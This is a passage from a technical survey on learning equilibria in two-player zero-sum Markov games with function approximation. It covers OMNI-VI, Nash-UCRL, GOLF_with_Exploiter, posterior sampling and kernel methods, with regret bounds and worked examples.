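The two-step game from the first section illustrates the size of the bonuses. It has one feature for matching in the starting state or in M and one for everything else. Suppose β = dH = 4, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the players have finished 1,248 episodes. Their actions matched at step 1 in 624 episodes, which led to M, and matched again at M in 288 of those. At step 1 both diagonal entries of Λ are 625, so the bonus is 4/25 = 0.16 for either feature. At step 2 the entries are 289 and 961, so the bonuses are 4/17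 ≈ 0.24 and 4/31 ≈ 0.13.

| State | Joint action | Q⁻ | True Q | Q⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M (step 2) | match | 0.76 | 1 | 1.23 |
| M (step 2) | no match | −0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Z (step 2) | any | −0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Start (step 1) | match | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Start (step 1) | no match | −0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |

At M, matching raises both estimates, so player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to avoid it. The only CCE is for both to randomise evenly and independently, which gives V⁺ = 0.68 and V⁻ = 0.32 around the true value of 0.5. The same happens at step 1, where V⁺ = 0.56 and V⁻ = −0.07 around the true value of 0.25. The difference of 0.63 is the algorithm's upper bound on the duality gap of its policies. Mixing evenly happens to be exactly optimal in this game, so the true gap is already zero, but the algorithm's bounds are still too loose to show this.

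### Why the players cannot solve their matrices separately

The CCE computation seems unnecessary. Player 1 could solve the zero-sum game with matrix Q⁺ and player 2 the one with matrix Q⁻, each using its own optimistic estimate. The value of the game Q⁺ would also be a correct upper bound on the Nash value.

The duality gap of the policies π and ν is V(†, ν) − V(π, †), so V⁺ has to be at least V(†, ν), the value of a best response to the policy ν that player 2 follows. An upper bound on the Nash value is not enough, because V(†, ν) is never below the Nash value and may be far above it. The following 2 × 2 stage game, in which player 1 chooses the row, shows the difference.

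| Joint action | Q⁻ | True Q | Q⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 1, column 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| row 1, column 2 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| row 2, column 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| row 2, column 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 looks at Q⁺ and chooses row 1, which guarantees 0.5, while row 2 might yield nothing. Player 2 looks at Q⁻ and chooses column 1, which holds player 1 to 0.1, while column 2 would allow 0.4. The upper estimate of 0.5 is indeed above the Nash value of the true game, which is 27/70, or about 0.39. But player 1's best response to column 1 is row 2, which earns 0.9. The true duality gap of the pair is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, while the estimated gap is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. An algorithm that used these estimates would underestimate its error and pass it on to earlier steps.

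Setting V⁺ instead to the best that player 1 could get against column 1 according to Q⁺, which is 1, would give a valid bound. But this value comes from row 2, and the players are about to play row 1. With separate features for each pair of actions, the episode would then provide no data about the entry that makes the bound so loose. Xie and colleagues therefore want V⁺ and V⁻ to be the values of the actions that the players take, so that playing tightens the bounds.

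A CCE meets both requirements. In this game, row 2 with column 1 is a CCE because player 1 would drop from 1 to 0.5 by switching rows, and player 2 gets 0 in either column. The other CCEs also play row 2, with column 1 at least half of the time. The values are V⁺ = 1 and V⁻ = 0. Both are valid bounds, since a best response to column 1 earns 0.9 and a best response to row 2 holds player 1 to 0. This strategy pair is worse than the separate solutions, with a true gap of 0.9, but the players take the joint action on which Q⁺ and Q⁻ disagree most.

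A Nash equilibrium of the stage game would work equally well, but it is much harder to compute, and the proof uses only the CCE inequality.

### Unstable values and rounding

CCEs complicate the proof. As in the one-player case, the regression targets depend on the same data as the fit, so the proof needs a finite net of candidate value functions. A net for the action-values gives a net for the state values if small changes in Q cause only small changes in V. This is true when V is the maximum over actions or the value of a zero-sum matrix game, but not when V is the value of a CCE.

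Xie and colleagues give a counterexample. In each cell below, player 1 maximises the first payoff and player 2 minimises the second. The example uses 0.01, but any small number works.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Game A, row 1 | 1.01, −1.01 | 0.01, −1 |
| Game A, row 2 | 1, −0.01 | 0, 0 |
| Game B, row 1 | 0.99, −0.99 | −0.01, −1 |
| Game B, row 2 | 1, 0.01 | 0, 0 |

Each payoff differs by at most 0.02 between the two games. In game A, row 1 is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and player 2 then prefers column 1, so the values are 1.01 and −1.01. In game B, row 2 is always better for player 1, and player 2 then prefers column 2, so both values are 0. Each game has only one CCE, so choosing among CCEs more carefully would not remove the jump in values. The example is also plausible for OMNI-VI, because the first payoff is never below the second, as upper and lower estimates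 require.

The policies are much more stable than the values. If the players use the CCE of game A in game B, neither can gain more than 0.01 by deviating. Xie and colleagues use this stability in OMNI-VI, which replaces Q⁺ and Q⁻ with nearby members of a fixed finite net before computing a CCE. It then averages the original Q⁺ and Q⁻ over the CCE of the rounded game. If rounding moves each entry by at most ε₀, this CCE is a 2ε₀-approximate CCE of the original game. There are finitely many rounded games, and therefore finitely many possible policies, so the net argument works again. With ε₀ = 1/(KH), rounding adds at most 8/K to the bound on each episode's gap, or 8 over all K episodes.

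Xie and colleagues show in an appendix how OMNI-VI can round its estimates without storing the net. Each estimate consists of d weights and a d × d matrix, and the algorithm rounds each of these numbers to a grid, which takes about d² operations. The grid is larger than the smallest possible net, but the bounds depend only on the logarithm of its size. Chen and colleagues overlook this appendix when they object that OMNI-VI must maintain the net, which would take memory exponential in d.

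The version for turn-based games, in which only one player moves in each state, also uses rounding. In these games the CCE reduces to a maximum of Q⁺ or a minimum of Q⁻. Where player 1 moves, V⁻ is the value of Q⁻ at the action that maximises Q⁺, so a tiny change in Q⁺ can switch the action at which Q⁻ is evaluated.

Xie and colleagues left open whether a better analysis could avoid rounding in linear games. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (Zheng and Lin, 2025) still uses the same subroutine for the same reason, in games with many players whose dynamics may change after training. The problem does not arise when the stage games are zero-sum, as in the variant of OMNI-VI that controls only player 1. Equilibrium notions that vary smoothly with the payoffs would also avoid it.

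### From confidence bounds to a regret bound

The proof has four steps, and each uses a different part of the algorithm.

The first controls the regression error. If V⁺ₕ₊₁ were a fixed function, the standard bound for ridge regression would put the error of φᵀw⁺ at about H√d · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). The bound has to hold for the whole net, though, and the logarithm of the net's size grows like d², because each function in it has a d × d matrix among its parameters. This d² ends up under a square root and turns √d into d. With high probability, for all states, actions, steps and episodes,

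|φᵀw⁺ − (r + E[V⁺ₕ₊₁(s′)])| ≤ β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), with β ≈ dH,

and the same holds for w⁻ and V⁻. This step relies on the optimistic closure of linear games.

The second step is optimism, meaning that V⁺ is at least the best-response value V(†, ν) and V⁻ is at most V(π, †), apart from rounding errors. The argument runs backwards over the steps. If the claim about V⁺ holds at step h + 1, the regression bound implies that Q⁺ₕ is at least the action-value Qₕ(†, ν) of a best response to ν. Therefore

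V⁺ₕ(s) = E_σ[Q⁺ₕ(s, a, b)] ≥ max over a′ of E_ν[Q⁺ₕ(s, a′, b)] ≥ max over a′ of E_ν[Qₕ(†, ν)(s, a′, b)] = Vₕ(†, ν)(s).

The first inequality is the definition of a CCE applied to player 1. Separate solutions violate this inequality. In the 2 × 2 example, its left side would be 0.5 and its right side 1. Player 2's half of the CCE definition gives the bound for V⁻. The duality gap of each episode's policies is therefore at most V⁺₁ − V⁻₁ + 8/K at the initial state.

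It remains to show that V⁺₁ − V⁻₁ shrinks. Let δₕ be the difference V⁺ₕ − V⁻ₕ at the state that the players reach at step h. Both values average over the same σ from which the players draw their actions, so δₕ equals Q⁺ₕ − Q⁻ₕ at the joint action they take, plus a chance error with mean zero. By construction Q⁺ₕ and Q⁻ₕ are two bonuses apart, and the two regression errors can add up to two more. This gives the recursion

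δₕ ≤ δₕ₊₁ + 4β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) + chance error,

and hence V⁺₁ − V⁻₁ is at most four times the sum of the bonuses along the path, plus chance errors. In the worked example the regression errors nearly vanish, and the difference of 0.63 is about twice the average sum of bonuses. Over all episodes the chance errors add up to about H√T, which is less than the main term.

The last step bounds the sum of the bonuses with the elliptical potential lemma, a bandit argument that LSVI-UCB also uses. A visit with feature vector φ multiplies the determinant of Λ by 1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. The determinant starts at 1 and, because feature vectors have length at most 1, never exceeds (1 + K)ᵈ. The quantities φᵀΛ⁻¹φ at one step therefore sum to at most 2d log(1 + K) over K episodes, whatever the players do. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their square roots sum to at most √K times √(2d log(1 + K)). The rest of the calculation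 is the same as for LSVI-UCB and again gives a total duality gap of about √(d³H⁴K) = √(d³H³T). In this analysis, adding the second player changes the bound only by constant factors. The number of actions doesn't appear in the bound, although it does affect the size of the linear programs.

Of its K pairs of policies, the learner can keep the one from the episode with the smallest V⁺₁ − V⁻₁, which it has already computed. As with LSVI-UCB, about d³H⁴/ε² episodes are then enough for a gap of ε. With d = H = 10 and ε = 1, which is 5% of the largest possible gap, that makes 10³ × 10⁴ = 10⁷ episodes before constants and logarithms.

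OMNI-VI runs in time polynomial in d, H, K and the number of actions, because it needs values only at states that have occurred in play. The value estimates change between episodes, so computing the regression targets in episode k requires solving a stage game at each of the k − 1 stored next states for almost every step. Over 10⁷ episodes of ten steps, this takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ linear programs. The guarantee covers the worst case, and easy games may need far fewer episodes, but it does not show that the algorithm is practical for large games.

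### A faster algorithm for linear mixture games

Xie and colleagues point out that the √T in OMNI-VI's bound is unavoidable, but known lower bounds left room for improvement in d and H. Chen and colleagues closed this gap for linear mixture games, where the learner has to find only the d mixture weights θₕ. Their algorithm, Nash-UCRL, keeps OMNI-VI's two-sided estimates and the CCE in each stage game but replaces the regression.

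In a linear game, the regression weights depend on the value function. Each new V⁺ requires new targets for all the old transitions, and this reuse of data is why OMNI-VI needs a net. In a mixture game, the same θₕ works for every value function V, and the regression input φ_V, the sum of φ(s′ | s, a, b)V(s′) over next states, changes instead. After each step, Nash-UCRL stores φ_V and the target V(s′) for that episode's V, and never revises either. Because V was fixed before s′ was drawn, the noise in the target is ordinary sampling noise, so the algorithm needs no net and therefore no rounding.

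Nash-UCRL also weights the data. A transition whose next value varies little carries more information about θₕ, so the regression divides each squared error by an estimate of the variance of V(s′). The same model provides this estimate. Since V² is also a function of the next state, a second regression can predict the expectation of V², and

Var V(s′) = ⟨φ_{V²}, θₕ⟩ − ⟨φ_V, θₕ⟩².

The algorithm adds a margin for estimation error and never uses a variance below H²/d, so that no single observation gets too much weight. It runs these two regressions separately for the upper and lower values.

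The benefit comes from a fact about whole episodes. If the variance of V(s′) were as large as H² at every step, the variances would add up to H³ per episode. But the total reward of an episode lies between −H and H, so its variance is at most H², and this variance is the expected sum of the variances at the individual steps. The average step therefore contributes only about H. In the analysis, the regret is about d√H times the square root of the sum of all variances. That sum is about HT instead of H²T, which improves the result from dH√(HT) to dH√T. The full bound is

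√(d²H² + dH³) · √T + d²H³ + d³H²,

up to logarithms, and dH√T is the leading term when d ≥ H and T ≥ d⁴H². The part with dH³ comes from the floor on the variances.

Nash-UCRL finds an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium within about (d²H³ + dH⁴)/ε² episodes. For d = H = 10 and ε = 1 this is 2 × 10⁵, against 10⁷ for OMNI-VI. The comparison somewhat favors Nash-UCRL, because it is given the rewards and the features of every possible next state. It also has to compute φ_V, and Chen and colleagues prove a polynomial running time only for features that factor into a part for s′ and a part for (s, a, b), provided that an oracle can sum the first part times V over next states by evaluating only a limited number of them. The model is also inefficient for tabular games. A game with S states and A and B actions needs d = S²AB, which makes the regret bound larger than the best tabular bound that Chen and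 colleagues cite, √(H²SABT), by a factor of √(S³AB).

### The lower bound

In general, no algorithm can achieve regret of lower order than dH√T. Chen and colleagues prove this using games in which player 2's actions affect neither the rewards nor the transitions. In such a game, player 1's best response earns the optimal one-player value and player 2 cannot lower the value of π, so the duality gap of (π, ν) is exactly what π loses compared with an optimal policy. Any lower bound on one-player regret therefore carries over, and Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020) had proved one of order dH√T in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*.

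A chain of states shows where this rate comes from. At each state of the chain, the player chooses a vector a of d − 1 signs. With probability 1/H + ⟨μₕ, a⟩, the game jumps to a state that gives reward 1 at every remaining step, and otherwise it moves to the next state of the chain. Each entry of μₕ is +Δ or −Δ, and the player does not know which. A typical episode stays on the chain long enough to test many steps, and the reward depends on about dH unknown signs.

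One wrong sign lowers the probability of a jump by 2Δ and costs a reward of about ΔH. To notice a difference of this size in an event with probability 1/H, the player needs about 1/(HΔ²) episodes. If Δ is about 1/√(HK), then K episodes are too few, and the player keeps getting a constant share of the signs wrong. The loss per episode is about dH · ΔH, which over K episodes makes

K · dH² / √(HK) = dH√(HK) = dH√T.

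The construction needs at least about d²H episodes, because with fewer, the shifts would exceed the probability 1/H that they modify. The theorem of Chen and colleagues assumes such a condition, K ≥ (d − 1)²H/2, and a weaker one on the size of θₕ.

### The remaining gap for linear games

Chen and colleagues argue that the same lower bound holds for linear games. OMNI-VI's regret of √(d³H³T) is therefore within a factor of √(dH) of the best possible. A regret of dH√T would correspond to about d²H³/ε² episodes, or 10⁵ in the running example. Algorithms for general function classes already achieve this d² dependence in linear games, but they search over whole sets of functions, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently.

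For one player, He et al. closed the gap with variance weights and value estimates that never increase as data arrive. CCEs make such estimates harder to maintain, because V⁺ can rise even when no entry of Q⁺ does. Suppose that Q⁻ has the rows (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0), and Q⁺ has the rows (0.5, 1) and (0.4, 0.9). Row 1 is better for player 1 in both columns, player 2 minimizes Q⁻ by choosing column 1, and V⁺ is 0.5. If new data lower the first row of Q⁺ to (0.3, 0.8), row 2 becomes better for player 1, player 2 switches to column 2, and V⁺ rises to 0.9.

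The algorithm can't keep the smaller value of 0.5 either, because it bounded what player 1 could earn against column 1. Player 2 now plays column 2, against which the estimates still allow 0.9. In OMNI-VI, V⁺ bounds the value of player 1's best response to player 2's current policy, which changes from one episode to the next, whereas with one player it always bounds the optimal value.

Zheng and Lin do obtain a regret linear in d, of order dH · min{H, 1/σ} · √K, where σ is the smallest change in the dynamics that any player wants to guard against. Their result covers CCEs of general-sum games and uses an efficient algorithm in the style of OMNI-VI. However, it requires additional conditions on the features and transitions, and it assumes that the lowest value of any state is zero under every policy. For comparison, they cite an algorithm for ordinary linear games with many players. Its regret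 of √(d³H⁵K) depends on d in the same way as OMNI-VI's.

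## General function classes in two-player zero-sum games

OMNI-VI relies on the fact that in linear games the Bellman backup of any bounded function is linear in the features, so the backup stays linear when a bonus is added to the estimate. Most function classes, including neural networks, lack this property. In 2021 two groups found algorithms for general classes. They replace the bonus with a set of candidate functions that fit the data, and the shared CCE with a second player whose only job is to exploit the first.

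### Optimistic closure

Suppose the learner has a set C of candidate action-value functions that fit the data so far, and C contains the true equilibrium function Q*. In a game with one step, the natural extension of OMNI-VI is to look for two functions f and g in C and two policies μ and ν that meet two requirements at every state:

- Against ν, player 1 cannot get a higher value than μ gets under f, even by changing both the policy and the function in C.
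- Against μ, player 2 cannot get a lower value than ν gets under g, even by changing both the policy and the function in C.

Because Q* is in C, the average of f − g over the players' actions is then an upper bound on the duality gap.

The requirements are easy to meet under optimistic closure, which holds if the largest and smallest values in C at each state and joint action define functions that are also in C. These two functions are then the right f and g for any policies, so only OMNI-VI's CCE computation remains. In a linear game, an estimate with a bonus is not linear, but its backup is, which is enough for the regression at the previous step.

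In *The Power of Exploiter*, Jin, Liu and Yu show that without closure the two requirements may have no solution. Their example is rock, paper, scissors with these payoffs to player 1:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The set C contains this matrix and six others, each of which changes one entry from 1 to 1.1 or from −1 to −1.1. If player 2 mixes evenly, every row earns 0 under the true matrix. The candidate with 1.1 in row 1 raises that row's payoff to 0.1/3 ≈ 0.03 and leaves the other rows at 0, so player 1 does best by choosing row 1 alone. Similar candidates exist for rows 2 and 3, but none raises two rows at once, so a mixture always does worse than a single row. The same is true against every other strategy of player 2, and by symmetry player 2 must also choose a single column. But in rock,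 paper, scissors, two fixed actions are never best responses to each other.

If C were closed, it would also contain the matrix with all three wins at 1.1 and the matrix with all three losses at −1.1. Uniform mixing by both players would then meet the requirements, with values of 0.03 and −0.03. Adding such matrices to the class does not work in general, because completeness would then have to hold for the larger class too.

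Huang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards General Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, point out a second problem. The duality gap depends on what happens when one player switches to a best response, but the learner never plays those pairs of policies. A set of functions that fit the data bounds the errors only at states the learner has visited, whereas a bonus at every state bounds them wherever a best response might lead.

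### GOLF_with_Exploiter

Jin, Liu and Yu's algorithm extends GOLF, a one-player method, by adding an exploiter. The term comes from AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II that trained special opponents to find the weaknesses of its main agents.

The algorithm needs two Bellman operators. Let f(s, μ, ν) be the average of f(s, a, b) when the players draw their actions from μ and ν. The value of the stage game is V_f(s) = max over μ of min over ν of f(s, μ, ν), and μ_f is the policy of player 1 that attains it. If player 1's policy μ is fixed and only player 2 optimises, the value is V_f^μ(s) = min over ν of f(s, μ, ν). The operators are

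(𝒯f)(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + E[V_f(s′)] (the Nash Bellman operator),

(𝒯^μ f)(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + E[V_f^μ(s′)] (the μ-Bellman operator).

Applying 𝒯 backwards from the last step gives Q*. Applying 𝒯^μ in the same way gives Q^{μ,†}, the action-values of μ against a best-responding opponent. Realizability means that F contains Q* and every Q^{μ,†}. Completeness means that the auxiliary class G contains 𝒯f and 𝒯^μ f for every f in F. In both conditions, μ ranges over the policies derived from F.

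A candidate f consists of one function for each step. The algorithm measures its fit at step h by the squared loss

Lₕ(fₕ, fₕ₊₁) = Σ [fₕ(s, a, b) − r − V_f,ₕ₊₁(s′)]²,

summed over all transitions collected at that step. It keeps f in the set C if, at every step, this loss is at most β above the loss of the best function in G with the same targets. The comparison with G removes the variance of the next state's value. Each episode then proceeds as follows.

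1. The main player picks the f in C with the highest value V_f at the initial state, and plays its policy μ = μ_f. Call this value U.
2. The exploiter builds a second set from the same data, with V_f^μ in place of V_f in the targets. From this set it picks the function g under which μ earns the least, and plays the best response ν to μ according to g. Call this lower value L.
3. If U − L is below a threshold, the algorithm stops and outputs μ.
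4. Otherwise the players play μ and ν for one episode, and the algorithm updates its data and the set C.

The procedure learns a policy for player 1 only. A second run with the roles exchanged gives one for player 2.

With high probability, C contains Q* and the exploiter's set contains Q^{μ,†}. When both hold, U is at least the value V* of the game and L is at most V(μ, †), so player 1's loss V* − V(μ, †) is at most U − L. The exploiter's own policy may be very bad, but its loss doesn't need a bound because the algorithm never outputs that policy.

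The 2 × 2 game of the previous section, where separate solutions underestimated the true gap of 0.6, shows the difference. The main player and the exploiter again choose row 1 and column 1, with U = 0.5 and L = 0.1, so the estimate U − L is 0.4. Player 1's share of the true gap is only 27/70 − 0.3 ≈ 0.09, well below this estimate. The other 0.51 is player 2's loss from always choosing column 1.

The difference U − L is also small whenever f and g are accurate along the path that the players take. Expanding the values over the H steps gives

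U − V(μ, ν) ≤ Σₕ E[fₕ − 𝒯fₕ₊₁] and V(μ, ν) − L = −Σₕ E[gₕ − 𝒯^μ gₕ₊₁],

where both expectations are over episodes played with μ and ν. The first relation is an inequality because V_f assumes that player 2 minimises f, whereas the exploiter minimises g. Each term on the right is a Bellman residual, the difference between a function and its backup. If U − L is large, some residual must be large where the players go, and enough data from there will eliminate f or g.

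### Eluder dimension

How long this elimination takes depends on how much we can infer about errors elsewhere from an error in one place. The eluder dimension measures this for a class of functions, here the possible errors. A point x is ε-independent of earlier points x₁, …, xₙ if some function g in the class is small on all of them but large at x, meaning that √(Σ g(xᵢ)²) ≤ ε but |g(x)| > ε. The eluder dimension at level ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every point is ε′-independent of those before it.

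In a state with six joint actions, if the possible errors are all the constant functions, observing the error at one action determines it at the other five, so the dimension is 1. If the possible errors are instead six functions, each equal to 1 at one action and 0 at the others, finding no error at five actions does not rule out an error at the sixth, so the dimension is 6. The first class is infinite and the second has only six members, so the number of functions does not determine the dimension. If the errors are linear in two features, the dimension is 2 up to a logarithmic factor.

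In large games, the average error over a distribution of states is often easier to control than the error at every state. The distributional eluder dimension therefore replaces points with probability distributions and g(x) with the average of g over the distribution. *Decentralized Optimistic Hyperpolicy Mirror Descent* (2022) explains that the ordinary eluder dimension is the special case in which each distribution puts all its mass on one point.

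The multi-agent Bellman eluder dimension applies this to the residuals fₕ − 𝒯^μ fₕ₊₁, where f is in F and μ is a policy derived from any function in F. For each step, it takes the smaller of two dimensions. One uses single points, and the other uses the distributions over states and joint actions that arise when player 1 plays a policy derived from F and player 2 plays a best response according to some function in F. The dimension d is the largest of these values over all steps.

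A pigeonhole lemma uses d to bound the sum of the residuals over K episodes. It assumes that in every episode, the squares of the current function's average residuals under the distributions of all earlier episodes sum to at most β. Membership in the candidate set guarantees this up to constants. The residuals in the episodes actually played then sum to at most about √(dβK). The elliptical potential lemma plays the same role for linear functions in OMNI-VI.

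### The guarantee and its reward scale

Summing over the H steps gives the theorem of Jin, Liu and Yu. Under realizability and completeness, player 1's total loss over K episodes is at most about

H√(dK log(|F||G|)),

so about H²d log(|F||G|)/ε² episodes are enough for a loss of ε. For infinite classes, the number of functions needed to approximate every member replaces |F| and |G|. If the two conditions hold only up to errors ε_real and ε_comp, the final loss grows by a term of order H√d(ε_real + ε_comp).

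The number of states does not appear in the bound, and d is small for several kinds of game. For tables, d is at most about S·A·B. For linear functions that satisfy completeness with G = F, a weaker condition than linear rewards and transitions, it is at most about the number of features. In games with rich observations, the players see, for example, camera images, and each image belongs to one of m hidden situations that alone determine rewards and transitions. The learner does not know which image belongs to which situation. A variant of the dimension that averages residuals over actions is then about m, regardless of the number of images. The version of the algorithm for this variant takes uniformly random actions at one step of each trajectory, and its bound is larger by a factor of A·B.

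In linear games, d and the logarithm of the size of the class are both about the number of features, so the bound becomes H²d²/ε² episodes. The bound for OMNI-VI is d³H⁴/ε², but the two papers use different reward scales. Jin, Liu and Yu cap the total reward of an episode at 1, while Xie and colleagues allow rewards between −1 and 1 at every step, so totals span a range of 2H. An accuracy of ε on the second scale is ε/(2H) on the first. Substituting this into the first bound gives 4H⁴d²/ε², which improves on OMNI-VI by a factor of d and has the same dependence on H.

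OMNI-VI is worse by this factor because its net must cover the bonus functions. GOLF_with_Exploiter is optimistic only about the initial state, so it needs to cover only the d weights of a linear function.

### Alternate optimism and posterior sampling

Huang and colleagues found nearly the same algorithm at the same time. They call its principle alternate optimism, meaning that the learner first chooses a policy for player 1 optimistically and then holds it fixed while choosing player 2's response. Their algorithm, AOVE (Alternate Optimistic Value Elimination), keeps pairs of a policy and a function that together fit the data. It can be given any policy class Π and looks for the best policies within it. If F is finite and Π consists of the policies derived from F, the guarantee matches that of GOLF_with_Exploiter.

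Huang and colleagues measure complexity with the minimax eluder dimension, which uses only residuals of the Nash Bellman operator and evaluates them at single points. This version applies when the learner controls one player, and AOVE uses a variant with backups for fixed policies. The measure of Jin, Liu and Yu can be smaller than a pointwise one because it can evaluate residuals over distributions instead.

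Huang and colleagues allow rewards between −1 and 1 per step, but their candidate functions take values between 0 and 1, and the proof for general classes treats this range as constant. A separate proof for linear games with one controlled player allows values up to H, but a factor of H in one lemma seems to be missing from the next. The stated regret is dH√K, but restoring the factor gives dH²√K, which agrees with the converted bound for GOLF_with_Exploiter.

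Huang and colleagues also give a model-based algorithm, AOME, which eliminates whole models of the game instead of value functions. It discards a candidate model if some function in a given class of test functions can distinguish the model's predictions from the observed transitions. Unless a round's policy is already good enough, one of the two models used to compute it makes a noticeable error at some step, and elimination then shrinks an ellipsoid enclosing the remaining models to at most 3/5 of its volume. The algorithm therefore needs about HW rounds, up to a logarithmic factor, where the witness rank W measures how many independent ways models can be wrong. It uses about H³W²A/(κ²ε²) episodes in total, where κ ≤ 1 describes how well the test functions detect errors that matter for values.

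Xiong, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games*, keep the main player and the exploiter, which they call a booster, but remove the maximisation over C. Their motivation is that optimistic methods can explore too much in typical problems, and sampling often works better in practice. The main player draws f at random with probability proportional to

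exp(λV_f(s₁)) × prior(f) × fit(f).

The fit term falls exponentially as the squared loss grows. Its normalisation cancels the variance of the next state's value, as comparing with G does in the other algorithm. The factor exp(λV_f(s₁)) gives more weight to functions with a high initial value. The booster samples in the same way but gives more weight to functions with a low value against the main player's policy.

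The proof uses a decoupling coefficient instead of the eluder dimension, and later work extends this coefficient to many players. The coefficient bounds the residuals in the current episodes in terms of the squared residuals of the same functions on earlier episodes. It is at most about H times the multi-agent Bellman eluder dimension. In linear games with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the regret is H²d√K, the same as for the optimistic algorithms after conversion. The guarantee holds on average over the algorithm's randomness, which is weaker than the high-probability guarantees of the optimistic methods.

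### Kernel mixture games

*Learning Two-Player Mixture Markov Games* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses a different approach to non-linear functions that keeps the bonus. In a kernel mixture game, the transition probability is an inner product ⟨φ(s′ | s, a, b), θₕ⟩, as in a linear mixture game, but φ and θₕ may have infinitely many entries. As before, θₕ does not depend on the value function, so the method of computing upper and lower estimates with a bonus and finding a CCE in each stage game still works.

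The algorithm, KernelCCE-VTR, never handles the infinite vectors. Ridge regression can be written in terms of inner products between data points, and the algorithm needs only

k(z₁, z₂) = ⟨φ_V₁(z₁), φ_V₂(z₂)⟩,

where z stands for a state and a joint action, and φ_V is the regression input of Nash-UCRL. With t − 1 earlier episodes, the computation involves a (t − 1) × (t − 1) matrix of such numbers at each step. Li and colleagues assume that an oracle can compute each entry efficiently, and the whole algorithm then runs in polynomial time.

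The bound depends on the effective dimension Γ instead of the number of features. Γ is the largest possible value of ½ log det(I + 𝐊/λ) over matrices 𝐊 of this kind, and is about d log K for d ordinary features. The regret bound is ΓH²√K for rewards between −1 and 1 per step. Weighting the data by estimated variances reduces it to ΓH^(3/2)√K when Γ is larger than H and K is large, which nearly matches the lower bound for linear mixture games.

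If the true transition law is within a distance ι of the model, the regret grows by a term of order √Γ·H²Kι. Li and colleagues use this bound to cover neural networks. A network whose weights stay close to their random initialization is nearly linear in those weights, with its gradient at initialization as the feature vector, so it can be treated as a slightly misspecified kernel model. This analysis does not cover networks whose features change substantially during training.

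### Which algorithms can be run

All figures in the table use rewards of order 1 per step and leave out constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Games | Episodes | d = H = 10, ε = 1 | Polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI-VI | linear | d³H⁴/ε² | 10⁷ | yes |
| GOLF_with_Exploiter | linear | d²H⁴/ε² | 10⁶ | none known |
| Posterior sampling with booster | linear | d²H⁴/ε² | 10⁶ | none known |
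| KernelCCE-VTR | linear mixture | d²H⁴/ε² | 10⁶ | yes, with the oracle |
| KernelCCE-VTR, variance-weighted | linear mixture | (d²H³ + dH⁴)/ε² | 2 × 10⁵ | yes, with the oracle |

GOLF_with_Exploiter is hard to run because it must first search C for the most optimistic function. OMNI-VI works backwards, so its estimate for step h + 1 is already fixed when it fits step h. GOLF_with_Exploiter has to choose the functions for all steps together, and fₕ₊₁ enters the loss at step h through the value of a matrix game. This makes C non-convex, so standard optimisation methods are not guaranteed to find the most optimistic function. Li and colleagues note that the problem is intractable even for linear functions. Posterior sampling replaces the search with a draw from a complicated distribution over the same functions, but Xiong, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be efficient either.

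Xiong, Wang and Yang (2023), in *A General Framework for Sequential Decision-Making under Adaptivity Constraints*, solve the hard search problem less often by updating the candidate set only when new data would improve it considerably. For a learner that controls one player, this keeps the regret at about H√(dK) with only about dH log K policy changes instead of one per episode, but each change still requires the search.

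*Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* gives an algorithm that needs only polynomially many samples and iterations, but it assumes a small concentrability coefficient, which avoids the exploration problem. There still seems to be no polynomial-time algorithm for general classes, and even the one-player problem was open when Jin, Liu and Yu wrote their paper. Some recent work addresses harder versions of the problem, such as the games with uncertain dynamics studied in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026).

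### Deep versions of the exploiter

In practice, researchers replace the search over candidate functions with gradient descent on a neural network. Lagoudakis and Parr observed long ago that minimax-Q could use a parameterised function, but with essentially no guarantees, as in ordinary Q-learning with function approximation. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2022) builds and tests two such algorithms with neural networks.

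Nash-DQN extends the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard one-player method, to two players. It trains a network Q(s, a, b) on randomly sampled past transitions. The target for each transition is the reward plus the discounted value of the stage game at the next state, computed with an older copy of the network to keep training stable. Both players collect data by playing the equilibrium of the current stage game, sometimes choosing random actions instead.

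Nash-DQN-Exploiter adds a second network, whose target assumes that player 1 keeps its current strategy while player 2 minimises, as in the μ-Bellman operator. During data collection, player 1 plays its equilibrium strategy from the first network, and player 2 plays the best response according to the second. Neither algorithm keeps a set of candidates or adds a bonus, so the guarantees above do not apply. Ding and colleagues cite guarantees only for tabular versions with optimistic exploration.

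They compared these algorithms with four methods that repeatedly train a best response to an opponent:

- Self-play (SP) trains against the opponent's latest policy.
- Fictitious self-play (FSP) trains against the average of the opponent's past policies.
- Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) does the same with a network that imitates the average.
- Policy space response oracles (PSRO) trains against an equilibrium mixture of past policies.

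Ding and colleagues argue that such methods treat the Markov game as one huge matrix game whose actions are complete policies. Even in a random game with six states, six actions per player and six steps, each player has 6³⁶ (about 10²⁸) deterministic policies.

In that game, Ding and colleagues trained each method for 50,000 episodes, then froze the policy and trained a new DQN for 30,000 episodes to exploit it. The exploiter earned 0.14 against Nash-DQN, 0.20 against Nash-DQN-Exploiter and 0.51 to 1.37 against the other methods. It earned 0.04 against an exact equilibrium strategy, where a true best response would earn 0.13. A trained exploiter's reward therefore underestimates exploitability.

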